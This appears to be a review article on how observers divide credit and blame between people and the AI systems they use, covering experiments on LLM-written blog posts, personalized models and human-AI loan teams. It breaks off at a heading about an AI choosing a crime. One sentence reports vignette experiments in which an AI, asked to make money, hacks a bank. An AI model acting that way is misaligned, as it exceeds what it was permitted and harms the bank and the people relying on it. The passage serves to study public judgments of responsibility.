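# How people assign credit and blame for outcomes produced jointly with AI

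## What credit and blame are, and why AI might separate them

When a person uses an artificial intelligence (AI) system to write, design or decide something, others still have to judge how much of the result is the person's doing. Pay, promotions, reprimands and lawsuits depend on that judgment. Researchers have studied it using experiments, workplace records and court cases, and their results conflict. In some studies, a person who uses AI gets less credit for a good result but the same blame for a bad one. In others, people assign part of the blame to the machine.

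In *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) gave people in four countries a story about Robin, who types a few short prompts into a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind ChatGPT, which produces text by predicting what comes next. Robin skims the resulting blog post and publishes it. The post helps a lot of readers in one version of the story, and in the other it is full of disinformation and harms them. Because Robin does the same thing in both versions, the case is useful for separating five ideas that people ordinarily group together as "responsibility".

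Causal responsibility is how much someone or something contributed to an outcome, regardless of whether they deserve anything for it. Robin has a lot of it in both versions, because the post required Robin's prompts and decision to publish. The LLM has some too. Credit is the praise, recognition or reward that observers think a person deserves for a good outcome, and blame is the moral criticism they think a person or system deserves for a bad one. Philosophers often use "blame" more broadly, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Blame* (2014) also includes sanctions and emotions such as resentment. Accountability means having to answer for an outcome and being open to sanctions for it. An editor who was on vacation when Robin published the post may be accountable for it without having caused it. Liability is a legal duty to pay or be punished for harm, and a court could find that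 Robin has none even if every reader thinks Robin behaved badly.

People give different answers when researchers ask about causing and blame separately. Cheung, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution of Responsibility Between Agents in a Causal Chain*, told 90 British participants about Adam, who instructs Ben to attack a woman, who then dies. On a scale where the two men's shares added up to 100, participants gave Ben about 58 points for causing the death but 54 for blame, so Adam's share rose from about 42 to 46. The shift is small but sensible, since Adam never touched the victim. British and American criminal law goes further and generally treats the person who orders a killing as at least as culpable as the killer. Robin's position is somewhat like Adam's, except that Ben could have refused.

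Admiring a product is different from praising its producer. Maslen, Savulescu and Hunt (2019), in *Praiseworthiness and Motivational Enhancement*, point out that people can admire a computer-generated artwork or a cheetah's sprint with no one to praise for it. Similarly, a reader can love Robin's post and think Robin deserves no praise for it. Deserving praise can also differ from deserving a reward. Bowman-Smart and Savulescu (2020), in *The Ethics of Motivational Neuro-Doping in Sport*, distinguish the athlete who deserves praise from the athlete who deserves the prize. "Credit" covers both praise and reward, and experiments sometimes measure one and sometimes the other.

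### How people decide on blame

Nearly everything psychologists knew about blame before LLMs came from stories about people acting on their own. *A Theory of Blame* (Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe, 2014) gives the most detailed account, called the "path model". In this model, an observer first notices that something has violated a norm, and then asks whether an agent caused it. If no agent did, the observer may be angry or sad but has nobody to blame. If an agent did, the observer next asks whether they did it on purpose.

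If the act was intentional, the observer next considers the agent's reasons, which may justify it (self-defense) or make it worse (revenge). If it was unintentional, the observer asks whether the agent should have prevented the outcome and whether the agent could have, which Malle and colleagues call obligation and capacity. The observer blames the agent for an accident only if the answer to both questions is yes. Capacity includes being able to foresee the harm as well as being physically able to stop it.

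Robin's bad post falls under the second branch because Robin did not mean to spread disinformation. But someone who publishes advice owes readers some care, and Robin could easily have read the post properly. That is enough to blame Robin, whether or not Robin wrote any of the post.

Ethicists and lawyers distinguish recklessness from negligence. *On the Anatomy of Health-related Actions* defines a reckless person as one who knows that an act carries an unjustifiable risk, and a negligent person as one who does not know but should have. Someone who neither knew nor should have known is blameless. Publishing was reckless if Robin knew that LLMs invent facts, and probably negligent if Robin had never thought about it.

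Ordinary people seem to make roughly these distinctions. Kovacevic, Bonalumi and Heintz (2024), in *The importance of epistemic intentions in ascription of responsibility*, wrote stories about people who cause harm without knowing they will, and varied why they did not know. Participants held those who could have found out but chose not to about as responsible as those who knew all along (the difference was not statistically significant). They were much more lenient toward people who had no chance to find out. In a second experiment, participants were most lenient toward people who had checked and got wrong information. In a third, they gave lower ratings when checking would have taken real time and effort. Participants rated how "responsible" people were for the outcome, which is a bit vaguer than blame, but the pattern fits the path model well.

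Luck also affects blame. *Moral judgment as information processing*, a review of the field, describes an experiment by the psychologist Fiery Cushman in which Jenny, welding in a sculpture class, either burns her partner or doesn't. People judged how wrong her act was by what she wanted and believed, and whether her partner got burned made almost no difference. But when they assigned blame, they considered both her state of mind and the burn. By the same logic, publishing after a quick skim is equally wrong in both of Robin's stories, but observers will blame Robin mainly in the one that ends badly.

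*Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals*, a reply to Malle and colleagues, criticizes the path model, arguing that judgments of blame and judgments of cause influence each other. Malle and colleagues concede that there is little direct evidence on obligation, because most studies use stories where the obligation is obvious.

### What earns credit

Praise has been studied far less than blame. *A Theory of Moral Praise* (Anderson, Crockett and Pizarro, 2020) found 22 published papers that compared the two (or compared judgments of good acts with judgments of bad ones), and 20 of them reported some asymmetry. The paper explains this by the different purposes of praise and blame. Wrongly blaming someone can ruin a relationship or provoke retaliation, so people want evidence about cause and intention first. Wrongly praising someone does little harm. On this theory, praise is mostly a way of finding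 and keeping good partners, so it depends more on signs of character, such as decent motives, hard work or sacrifice, than on how much good the act did. For instance, people judge breaking a promise to be worse than keeping it, but they don't judge exceeding a promise to be any better than keeping it.

This may not apply to Robin, for two reasons. First, Anderson and colleagues deliberately leave out praise for achievement, such as good grades or athletic wins, and writing a useful blog post is at least partly an achievement. Second, newer evidence points the other way. In *Which Matters More*, Li, Xiao and Sun (2025) had over 600 people rate stories about harm and another 600 or so rate stories about help. Blame depended mainly on intention (standardized weight 0.70, against 0.26 for the outcome), whereas praise depended more on the outcome. If that holds generally, a post that helped thousands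 of people should earn Robin some credit even if Robin put little effort into it. Neither work tested AI, and Li and colleagues did not vary effort, so the question remains fairly open.

The fullest account of praise for achievements is a philosophical one by Maslen and colleagues, writing about drugs that make it easier to work. They argue that praise depends on a voluntary and costly commitment to something valuable. The commitment can be costly in effort, time, money, lost opportunities or years of training, so Usain Bolt can smile at the cameras while winning an Olympic final and still deserve praise for it. Empirically, people do tend to give less praise for enhanced performance. Santoni de Sio, Faber and colleagues call this the "less praise intuition" in *Why less praise for enhanced performance?*, and look for its source in the nature of the activity. Doing it the hard way may be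 the whole point of a sport, but this is much less clear for a blog post.

Anderson, Nichols and Pizarro (2024), in *Praise is for actions that are neither expected nor required*, asked 150 Americans to name one act that is a duty and one that goes beyond duty, and to rate both for praise and blame on seven-point scales. Going beyond duty earned more praise than doing a duty (5.5 against 3.8), and failing to do a duty earned more blame than failing to go beyond it (4.8 against 3.3). Reading an AI-drafted post before publishing it is one of a writer's plainest duties, so a writer who does it carefully should expect little praise, and one who skips it should expect blame if the post does harm.

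### The argument that AI pulls the two apart

In 2023 a group of philosophers and ethicists put these ideas together and applied them to LLMs. Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues, in *Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry*, argue roughly as follows:

1. Carelessness is enough for blame. A person can deserve it for a harm they never intended, if they were reckless or negligent.
2. Credit takes more. To deserve it, a person has to put in some effort, show some talent or make some sacrifice.
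3. An LLM lets people produce good text with very little of any of these.
4. The LLM does not take over the duty of care. It cannot judge the quality of its own information, so whoever uses the text still has to vet it.
5. So the user deserves less credit when the text does good, and no less blame when it does harm.

The credit–blame asymmetry is the claim that using AI lowers the credit users deserve for good outcomes but not the blame they deserve for bad ones. Porsdam Mann and colleagues worry that it could leave workers supervising machines and answering for the failures, while nobody gets credit for the successes. They want authors to disclose whether, how and why they used an LLM, partly so that people vetting the text take extra care and partly because whether and how they used it affects how much credit they deserve.

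The argument is about what people *deserve*, and it comes from a short comment piece with no data. Whether it is right does not depend on how the public assigns credit and blame. Experiments can test only what people think, so they provide only indirect evidence for or against it.

Steps 2 and 3 are weaker than they look. Step 2 requires effort *or* talent *or* sacrifice, so taking away the effort does not settle the matter. Someone with twenty years in a field may write a two-line prompt that nobody else would have thought of, reject nine drafts and recognize the one that is right. That takes talent, and the twenty years were a sacrifice. Porsdam Mann and colleagues allow for some of this, since they say that a user's claim to intellectual property depends on the labor or creativity the user puts in. But one of the works they cite for step 2 is a paper in which Maslen and colleagues argue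 at length that effort is *not* the fundamental ground of praise. In an example that fits AI rather well, a researcher racing to treat a deadly virus can do all the calculations by hand or use a new tool that does most of the work. Maslen and colleagues think a researcher who insists on working by hand is reckless and deserves less praise than one who uses the tool.

The public does not seem to regard AI work as effortless either. *Public Opinions About Copyright for AI-Generated Art* (2024) reports a study of 432 people in which some made images for an AI art competition and others judged them. Participants thought that making AI art takes creativity and effort, though not skill. When asked who the author was, they most often named the user and the artists whose work had trained the model. So step 3 holds for Robin, who did next to nothing, but it cannot be assumed for everyone who uses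 AI. It probably holds least for people who mainly choose and correct, although the finding about duties suggests they will get little praise for correcting anyway.

Step 4 does not always hold, because in the path model nobody deserves blame for an accident they could not have foreseen, and some AI errors are very hard to foresee. A made-up statistic in a blog post takes a minute to look up, but a subtle mistake in a long technical analysis might take an expert days to find, and the person may have turned to AI because they were not an expert. The results of Kovacevic and colleagues suggest that observers would blame that person less, and would blame someone who checked carefully and was misled even less. In cases like these, AI would lower the blame, and the asymmetry would shrink or disappear.

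One decent reply is that a user need not foresee the particular error, only that errors of that kind happen. The law is unsettled on this point, but Cheung and colleagues note that courts may convict a defendant who should have foreseen the general type of harm, even if nobody could have predicted exactly how it would happen. By now most users know that chatbots make things up, and the chatbots carry a notice saying so. Tech Policy Press, in *How shifting responsibility for AI harms undermines democratic accountability*, objects that such a notice quietly shifts the work of verification onto users, while the product's confident tone encourages them to trust it. That seems a fair complaint about the companies, but it does not do much to excuse Robin, who skimmed.

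Hindsight also makes the user look more blameworthy. *Dissolving the Puzzle of Resultant Moral Luck* cites extensive evidence that events look more predictable once people know they have happened. An error that no reasonable person would have caught at the time can therefore look obvious once the damage is known.

A harder problem is that there is no clear standard of reasonable care with AI. Negligence means falling short of what an ordinarily careful person would do, and that standard comes from established practice. *Mele's Digital Zygote*, a paper about the developers of neural networks, argues that past practice is a poor guide for a technology that is still changing. The same problem applies to users, because people haven't agreed whether a careful person must read every line of AI output, spot-check it, or have a second AI check it. Until there is some agreement, two observers can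 accept every step of the argument and still disagree about whether a given user was careless.

The argument also assumes that the LLM is a tool. Malle and colleagues think an agent is open to blame only if it can understand norms and adjust its behavior to them. If observers came to see an AI that way, it could share the blame, as Ben does with Adam. Experiments can test whether observers do see an AI this way.

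### Two claims that sound alike

The claim that people blame more than they praise is separate from the claim that AI use changes blame and credit differently, but evidence for one is easy to mistake for evidence for the other.

The first has nothing to do with AI. In *Asymmetric morality*, Guglielmo and Malle (2019) ran four studies to test whether people blame bad acts more than they praise comparably good ones. In the most careful study, they matched sentences that differed by only a verb or so, such as "Tracy decided to steal from a children's charity" and "Tracy decided to donate to a children's charity", so that the bad acts were about as bad as the good ones were good. Participants who made only one kind of judgment gave more blame than praise, 5.8 against 5.1 on a seven-point scale. Participants who switched between different questions showed no reliable difference. Across all four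 studies, the average gap was 0.34 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.64. The effect is probably real, but it is modest and does not appear under all conditions.

The second claim is the one that Porsdam Mann and colleagues need, and testing it takes four measurements:

**Asymmetry = (credit without AI − credit with AI) − (blame without AI − blame with AI)**

The first bracket is the credit reduction, meaning how much credit a person loses when observers know that AI helped with the same good result. The second is how much blame the person sheds when AI helped with the same bad one. Some invented ratings out of 100 show how the formula behaves:

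| Pattern | Credit without → with AI | Blame without → with AI | Asymmetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blame always higher, AI changes nothing | 50 → 50 | 80 → 80 | 0 |
| Credit falls, blame stays put | 70 → 50 | 70 → 70 | +20 |
| Both fall equally | 70 → 50 | 70 → 50 | 0 |
| Credit stays put, blame rises | 70 → 70 | 70 → 90 | +20 |
| Blame falls more than credit | 70 → 60 | 70 → 40 | −20 |

In the top row, blame exceeds credit by 30 points, yet the asymmetry is zero. Earp and colleagues found more blame than credit in every condition they analyzed, including the one where Robin used no AI, and described this as consistent with the theorized asymmetry. On its own, this finding fits the first claim equally well. They cautioned that comparing ratings from two different scales is questionable, and then analyzed credit and blame separately.

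The fourth row gives the same +20 total as the second, but in the fourth the user has lost no credit. A positive total is therefore not enough to support the argument. The first bracket must be clearly above zero, and the second must be around zero or below.

The formula also only partly solves the problem of scales. Subtracting within each scale removes any constant gap between blame and credit, but the last subtraction still treats a point of credit as equal to a point of blame. And if blame is already near the top of its scale without AI, it can hardly rise.

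The older research also doesn't clearly predict a positive number. Guglielmo and Malle also found that blame rose steadily as a person went from thinking about a bad act to wanting it to planning it, while praise for good acts rose much less (the slopes differed by about 0.67 standard deviations). Anderson and colleagues likewise conclude that praise is less sensitive than blame to who caused what. So if observers think the AI took *control* away from the user, blame should fall further than credit, as in the bottom row of the table. If they think it took away the *effort*, credit should fall and blame should stay the same. Robin's story pushes readers toward the second view, because they are told outright that Robin could have read the post and only skimmed it.

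## Experiments on how much credit or blame an AI user deserves

Robin's story comes from an experiment that provides all four numbers in the formula. Between July and September 2023, Earp and colleagues surveyed people in the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Singapore, and kept the 1,802 who passed their checks. Each participant read one version of the story. Robin either wrote the post by hand using information from the internet, prompted a standard LLM such as ChatGPT, or prompted a personalized LLM with extra training on Robin's earlier writing. Robin skimmed the post in every version.

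Participants whose story ended well rated how much of the credit Robin deserved to take for the outcome, from 0 (none at all) to 100 (all of it). Those whose story ended badly rated blame from 0 to 100 instead.

### What happened to Robin's credit and blame

Using the standard LLM cost Robin 24.7 points of credit in the US, 18.5 in the UK and 11.8 in China. Blame did not fall significantly anywhere. It rose by 11.4 points in the UK, which Earp and colleagues had not expected, and the changes in the US and China were not statistically significant. For the US, the formula gives 24.7 − (−5.5) = 30.2, because blame went up by 5.5 points and so the user shed less than none of it. The other totals work the same way:

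| Country | LLM | Credit lost | Change in blame | Asymmetry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US | Standard | 24.7 | +5.5 | 30.2 |
| US | Personalized | 7.2 | +2.7 | 9.9 |
| UK | Standard | 18.5 | +11.4 | 29.9 |
| UK | Personalized | 4.2 | +13.2 | 17.4 |
| China | Standard | 11.8 | −3.1 | 8.7 |
| China | Personalized | 6.7 | +2.2 | 8.9 |

Singapore is missing from the comparison between people who wrote with AI and people who wrote without it because of a programming error. Participants there who were supposed to read about a post written without AI saw information about LLMs before giving their ratings, so Earp and colleagues excluded that group's ratings.

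The American and British totals for the standard LLM are almost identical, but the American total is mostly lost credit, while more than a third of the British total is extra blame. Porsdam Mann and colleagues had argued only that blame would stay the same, so British participants blamed AI users more than the theory requires.

The published test statistics imply a 95% confidence interval for the standard LLM's total of about 20 to 40 points in both the US and the UK, and about 2 to 16 in China. All three totals are probably above zero, though the Chinese one could be tiny.

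Converting each change into standard deviations, which measures it against how much people's ratings varied, partly solves the problem of comparing two scales. The asymmetry is then 1.3 standard deviations in the US, 1.4 in the UK and 0.4 in China. The pattern is the same as in the raw points, so it doesn't seem to be a quirk of that measure. The usual gap between blame and credit doesn't explain it either, because the formula removes that gap.

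### How far to trust the result

Earp and colleagues found no significant difference in blame, but this doesn't show that blame stayed the same. Among American participants, blame rose by 5.5 points, with an uncorrected interval from just above 0 to about 11. The rise would have been significant (p ≈ 0.04) if Earp and colleagues had not, rightly, corrected for making three comparisons at once, and it looks more like a small rise than no change. In China, blame fell by 3.1 points, with an interval from a fall of about 7 to a rise of about 1, so using AI may have slightly reduced how much Chinese participants blamed Robin. To show that blame stayed the same, researchers would have to decide in advance how small a change counts as none and then rule out anything bigger, and Earp and colleagues report no such test.

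Still, the argument for an asymmetry depends mainly on AI use not reducing blame. The American and British data support this fairly strongly, at least for users as careless as Robin.

The study's main limitation is that Robin is careless in every version of the story, which favors the asymmetry being tested. If Robin had spent the afternoon checking each claim, participants might have assigned less blame for an AI's error and more credit when the post did good. The study doesn't measure how much this would shrink the asymmetry.

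Someone who writes a post by hand has already read every sentence, and has presumably looked at the sources, before the final skim, while someone who prompts an LLM may have read nothing until then. The AI user has therefore taken less care overall, even though both skim the post, and this might be why British participants blamed AI users more. Earp and colleagues suggest another explanation, that people suspect a personalized LLM of repeating errors from Robin's past work. But that can't explain the 11-point rise with the standard LLM, which had no special access to Robin's work.

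The wording of the credit question also matters. Earp and colleagues asked how much *of the credit* Robin deserved to take, on a scale that went up to "all of it". Participants could lower Robin's rating because Robin did little, or because they thought a share belonged to the LLM or to the people whose writing trained it. Their comments included both kinds of reason. One American said the LLM "did all of the work", while others complained that Robin had shown little effort or creativity. If participants were dividing a fixed amount of credit, part of the 24.7 points may have gone to the LLM.

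The comparison between countries is less reliable than the comparisons within them, so it would be rash to conclude that Chinese people care less about who wrote what. Earp and colleagues excluded 30% of the British participants and 28% of the Americans, mostly for failing a comprehension check, but under 10% of the Chinese. They also recruited the Chinese sample through a different survey company. The check came before the story and tested whether participants knew how an LLM produces its output, so those who failed presumably knew little about LLMs. The final samples match each country's population in age and gender, but the remaining participants probably understand AI better than the public does.

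Earp and colleagues preregistered (publicly committed to in advance) only their predictions about personalized versus standard LLMs. They did not preregister a prediction about the comparison with writing without an LLM, on which the asymmetry between credit and blame depends. The same researchers had proposed the theory, so it would help if a rival team repeated the study with a preregistered prediction about blame.

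Participants today would also have more experience with AI. In mid-2023, ChatGPT was less than a year old, and the story began by telling participants that they "may have heard of a new technology". Attitudes to authorship may not have changed much since then, though. UQ SchoolsNet's *Rethinking authorship in the Age of AI*, a summary of survey research, reports that many people still tie authorship to human identity and intention, even as the technology has changed. This makes it more likely that the credit reduction has lasted. It is weaker evidence about blame, since people's ideas of reasonable care could change as they learn which mistakes AI makes.

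### Training the AI on your own work

In the US, Robin got 17.6 points more credit with the personalized LLM than with the standard one, recovering most of the 24.7 points lost with the standard LLM. In the UK, Robin recovered 14.3 of the 18.5 points lost. The gain from personalization was also 17.6 points in Singapore, but it was only 5.1 points in China and was not statistically significant there.

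Personalizing the LLM seems to have restored most of Robin's credit in the US and the UK. Credit was still 4 to 7 points lower than for writing by hand in all three countries with a comparison group, and the difference in China only just missed significance (p = 0.058). Earp and colleagues' statement that Robin got about as much credit with a personalized LLM as for writing by hand is therefore a bit too strong.

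Robin does the same work on this post in both AI versions, so effort on the post can't explain the gain in credit. Participants seem to have given credit for earlier work. One British man wrote that if the AI had learned from Robin's work, Robin could "take a lot of credit for the output". This fits the view of Maslen and colleagues that years of training can be part of what makes someone praiseworthy. But other participants said that the ideas in the post were originally Robin's, and Earp and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't separate credit for earlier work from credit for originality.

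The effect also appears with pictures. *Personalizing AI art boosts credit, not beauty* (Khan, Mikalonytė and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies with 774 British participants. Participants saw identical paintings described as made by hand, with a standard image generator, or with one personalized to the artist. They gave the artist more credit and authorship when the generator was personalized than when it was standard, but they did not find the paintings more beautiful and were no more willing to call them "true art".

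Several of the researchers behind the Robin study also worked on this one, so it isn't an independent replication. *Co-creating art with generative artificial intelligence* (Messer, 2024) comes closer to one. Across three experiments with 560 people, participants admired artists less after learning that the artists had worked with AI. The penalty was smaller for artists who had trained the AI on a curated set of images than for those who had only prompted an off-the-shelf generator. Messer attributes the penalty to a perceived lack of authenticity, meaning that the work seems to express less of the artist's own vision. Participants thought artists who used AI were more creative but less authentic, and authenticity mattered more. The penalty was also weaker for commercial work such as stock images, where people presumably expect little self-expression.

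Personalizing an LLM on a writer's own work can restore much of the credit the writer loses by using AI, but it helps less with blame. British participants still blamed Robin 13.2 points more for using a personalized LLM than for writing by hand, which accounts for most of the 17.4-point asymmetry in the table. Chinese participants blamed Robin 5.3 points more with the personalized LLM than with the standard one, although this difference was no longer significant after Earp and colleagues controlled for people's experience with LLMs and attitudes to technology.

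### What a user can do to keep the credit

People assume that AI writing takes very little time. In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) showed 254 people a story of about 200 words and told them that a human had written it, that an AI had written it, or nothing about the author. On average, participants guessed that a story labeled as human had taken nearly two and a half hours to write, and one labeled as AI far less. The label did not reliably change how creative or enjoyable they found the story. As with Khan and colleagues' paintings, participants' judgments of the work did not track their judgments of how it was made.

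Readers who know how much of a text AI wrote judge the writer more harshly as that share rises. *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025) sorted readers' explanations for their changed opinions, and 103 comments concerned laziness or a lack of personal effort. One reader, told that AI had written 70% of the text, complained that there was "barely any effort to proofread", so some readers want evidence of checking as well as writing.

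People seem to lose more credit for handing over the writing to AI than for handing over the ideas. Messer found that people were more accepting of artists who used AI to come up with an idea than of those who used it to carry one out. *Which Contributions Deserve Credit?* (He, Houde and Weisz, 2025) reports a similar finding from a survey of 155 workers at a large technology company. Participants imagined writing a document with help from an AI or a colleague, and said who should be credited as author for each kind of help. The researchers converted the answers to a scale from −3 (the participant is the sole author) through 0 (equal authors) to +3 (the helper is the sole author).

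| What the helper did | AI | Colleague | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected spelling and grammar | −2.74 | −2.15 | Yes |
| Added new ideas | −1.03 | −0.79 | No |
| Wrote half the text | −0.67 | −0.16 | Yes |
| Turned the participant's notes into a text | −0.04 | 0.17 | No |
| Wrote all of it when asked | 1.85 | 2.47 | Yes |
| Wrote all of it without being asked | 2.48 | 2.04 | No |

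An AI that contributed new ideas received secondary authorship, with the participant as the main author, while an AI that wrote up the participant's own notes received an equal share. This complicates the argument that AI users deserve credit because a brilliant two-line prompt takes talent. People may agree that it does and still think the AI did half the work by writing the text.

He and colleagues found that participants gave an AI about 0.6 points less credit when they had requested a complete text than when the AI had produced one unprompted. One participant explained that without the human's drive the article would not exist. When the helper was a colleague, who had started the text made no significant difference. Participants also rated initiative as more important when the helper was an AI (3.95 out of 5, against 3.46 for a colleague), and the amount of writing as less important (3.87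 against 4.24). No participant mentioned the AI's effort, and He and colleagues suggest that the amount matters more for a colleague because writing takes a person effort.

Checking may also protect credit, but the evidence for this is weaker. One of He and colleagues' participants thought the AI deserves at most half the authorship if a human directs and reviews its text, but is the main author if nobody reviews it. Another thought that any need for human review ruled out equal authorship for the AI. These are individual comments, and the experiment didn't vary review. If many people think this way, skimming reduced Robin's credit as well as inviting blame, and part of the 24.7-point loss was avoidable.

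In the AI art competition described earlier, people regarded users as authors even though the rules did not let users edit the images. *Public Opinions About Copyright for AI-Generated Art* predicts that people would attribute even more authorship to users who could edit, a plausible prediction that it did not test. But more editing may not always help. *Who Shaped What?* (2026), a study of a tool that links edits by the person and the AI to parts of a picture, concludes from earlier research that people consider originality and control as well as the amount of activity when they judge creative contributions. A user who struggles with a generator for an hour and then settles for whatever it produces may therefore get very little credit.

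If credit depends on a user's judgment, observers have to be able to see that judgment. TUM School of Management (2026) draws this lesson from research on art made with AI, and recommends replacing the "AI-generated" label with a description of how the person and the AI worked together. The Robin study gave participants that kind of description, but in it Robin only wrote a few prompts and skimmed the output. A version in which Robin rejects nine drafts and rewrites the tenth would be a much better test of whether judgment can earn a user credit in place of typing.

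Users don't always avoid the penalty by doing some of the work themselves. In six preregistered studies with 3,935 British participants, Claessens, Veitch and Everett found that people thought less of those who used AI for personal messages, such as love letters and apologies. According to the University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence*, this held even when users finished the message themselves, had good reasons for using AI and were honest about it. People criticized users much less for using AI to write computer code or make schedules. The researchers think effort matters partly as a sign of caring, which is expected of a wedding vow but not of a spreadsheet. A blog post is probably somewhere in between, so Robin's loss of credit shouldn't be taken as typical of all work done with AI.

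Nearly all of this evidence comes from imagined cases or from strangers' work. *Generative AI in creative education*, a study of art students, is closer to ordinary grading. Evaluators gave students who used AI lower scores for authorship, by 1.0 or 1.3 points depending on the statistical method, even though AI use was associated with stronger support for the creative process. The lower scores match the direction of the experimental results, but the study compared students who had chosen to use AI with similar students who hadn't, so the groups may have differed in other ways, such as their artistic habits.

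### Help from an AI and help from a colleague

So far, AI users have mostly been compared with people working alone, but many of them would otherwise have asked a colleague for help. Arthur Jago and Glenn Carroll compared help from an algorithm with help from a person in several creative and professional settings. UW Tacoma's *Who Made This?* reports that people gave producers more credit when an algorithm had helped them than when another person had given the same help. Jago and Carroll traced this to an assumption that algorithms need more supervision than human helpers do.

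This is consistent with the Robin study, because using AI can earn a person less credit than working alone but more than asking a colleague for help. In the table from He and colleagues, users show the same preference when judging their own work, usually keeping more authorship for themselves when the helper was an AI. Jago and Carroll's explanation is also easy to test. If people give credit for supervision because they assume it happened, they should give much less of it when told that Robin only skimmed.

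AI users do not always get more credit than people helped by humans, though. Formosa, Bankins and colleagues, in *Can ChatGPT be an author?*, asked 602 people about a writer who had a low, medium or high amount of help with a short novel, from either a person or an AI. The amount of help affected how far participants considered the writer an author, but whether it came from a person or an AI did not. However, they thought a human assistant deserved more authorship than an AI that had done the same work. So people can give an AI less credit without giving its user more. He and colleagues could not have detected this, because on their scale any credit the helper loses goes to the user.

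People may let users keep credit partly because they think the AI has no claim to it. In *Not All Authors Are Equal*, a set of experiments on plagiarism, participants were more lenient about copying small amounts of text from ChatGPT than about copying the same amount from a blog. The paper concludes that people treat ChatGPT as a resource with no moral claim to acknowledgment. On this view, users who take full credit for AI-written text take nothing from anyone, unlike people who take full credit for a colleague's paragraphs.

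How much credit people give an AI user for the same work depends partly on what they compare it with. *Will AI art devalue human creativity?* reports that people thought an artist who worked with AI contributed more when they had first considered art made by AI alone than when they compared the same collaboration with art made entirely by a person. A manager who thinks of AI drafts as the default may therefore give an employee more credit for editing one than a manager who is used to employees writing their own reports.

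Users can judge their own credit quite differently from how other people judge it. In a study by He and colleagues, participants imagined that they were writing a document, and their ratings favored themselves throughout. Even when a colleague had written half the text, participants put their own share slightly above equal. A reader with no stake in the document might be less generous to the user. The participants all came from one company and had all used generative AI, and nearly a third worked on developing, designing or studying it.

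The difference may be greater for blame. *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance* reports an experiment in which students who could freely use ChatGPT to answer questions, and then learned how they had done, tended to claim credit for right answers and hold the AI responsible for wrong ones. These students were in something like Robin's position, and their judgments reversed the pattern among British and American observers, who reduced Robin's credit but not the blame. Asking students to reflect on their own part in accepting or rejecting the AI's advice reduced the bias, though the experiment can't show why.

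## Experiments that divide responsibility between the person and the AI

Earp and colleagues asked how much credit or blame Robin deserved, but not how much the LLM did. Other researchers have asked people to judge both the person and the AI, and their results seem to conflict. In experiments about a bank's loan team, people held an employee more responsible for a mistake when the employee's partner was an AI rather than a colleague. In experiments about an AI that hacked a bank, people blamed the AI far more than the man who had asked it to make money. Both papers date from 2026, so changing public attitudes can't explain the difference.

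### Making a mistake with an AI partner

Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, ran four experiments with 1,801 people. Participants read about a loan team made up of either two employees or one employee and an AI system. An audit then found that the team had made a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants or lending people more than they could repay. Participants did not learn which team member had caused it. They divided responsibility on a slider from 0 to 100, where higher numbers meant more responsibility for the employee and less for the partner. In some versions, participants imagined they were the employee.

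| Experiment | Whose share | Mistake | With a human partner | With an AI partner | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The participant's | Discrimination | 40.8 | 47.8 | +7.0 |
| 2 | An employee's | Falsified client finances | 51.4 | 64.6 | +13.2 |
| 2 | An employee's | Wrong file numbers | 53.8 | 65.0 | +11.1 |
| 3 | The participant's | Loans too large to repay | 48.5 | 58.9 | +10.4 |
| 4 | An employee's (Jo) | Discrimination | 55.1 | 64.1 | +9.0 |
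| 4 | The participant's | Discrimination | 45.3 | 55.6 | +10.3 |

(Nyilasy and colleagues print both 64.6 and 65.6 for the falsified finances, but only 64.6 fits their other statistics.)

Having an AI partner raised the employee's share of the responsibility by about 10 points on average. The effect was almost as large for mixed-up file numbers as for falsified finances, so it doesn't seem to depend on how serious the mistake is.

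In the fourth experiment, participants assigned themselves 8 to 10 points less responsibility than they assigned Jo. But having an AI partner raised their own share about as much as it raised Jo's, which is surprising, because they could easily have blamed the AI. The finding would be more convincing if participants had had something to lose. The students described earlier, who actually answered questions with ChatGPT's help, tended to hold the AI responsible for their wrong answers.

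Participants also disagreed more when one partner was an AI. When both partners were human, most people put the slider near the middle. In the case of the falsified finances, the standard deviation was 11 points with a human partner and 23 with an AI partner. If the ratings for the AI partner were roughly bell-shaped, about a quarter of participants gave the AI the larger share. People assign less responsibility to an AI partner than to a colleague, but still quite a lot. In the first experiment, participants with an AI partner gave themselves slightly less than half.

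Nyilasy and colleagues think this happens because people see AI as having little autonomy. AI autonomy is how far the AI, rather than the person, chooses the goal or the means. A loan officer can question or override a recommendation, while the AI works within limits that other people set. In the second experiment, participants also divided 100 points of autonomy between the partners, giving the employee about 71 when the partner was an AI and about 53 when it was a colleague. This difference statistically accounted for 5.3 of the 12.2 points of extra responsibility.

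Nyilasy and colleagues tested two other explanations and found support for neither. The first was that working with AI makes people feel replaceable, so they accept responsibility to show that they matter. But participants with an AI partner did not feel significantly more threatened, and those who felt threatened took less responsibility. The second was that people hold an AI less responsible because they think it has no mind. Participants thought the AI had less of a mind than a colleague, but their ratings of its mind did not predict how they divided responsibility.

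The evidence that perceived autonomy explains how participants divided responsibility is weaker than it looks. Participants rated autonomy after responsibility and on the same kind of slider, so those who had moved the first slider toward the employee may have moved the second the same way to be consistent. They rated the AI's mind on a seven-point scale, which put perceived mind at a disadvantage as a competing explanation. Varying the AI's autonomy would have tested its effect directly, but Nyilasy and colleagues did not do this.

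Still, the explanation fits Jago and Carroll's idea that people expect an algorithm to need more supervision than a human helper, and so give its user more credit. A person who should be supervising a machine is also more responsible for its mistakes. If people think this way, replacing a colleague with an AI raises both the credit and the blame a person gets, perhaps by similar amounts.

The lending experiments can't settle this, because every scenario has a bad outcome. They also measured "responsibility" rather than blame, and they cover only bank loans. Nyilasy and colleagues did not preregister them, but all six comparisons show an effect in the same direction, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

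### When the AI chooses the crime

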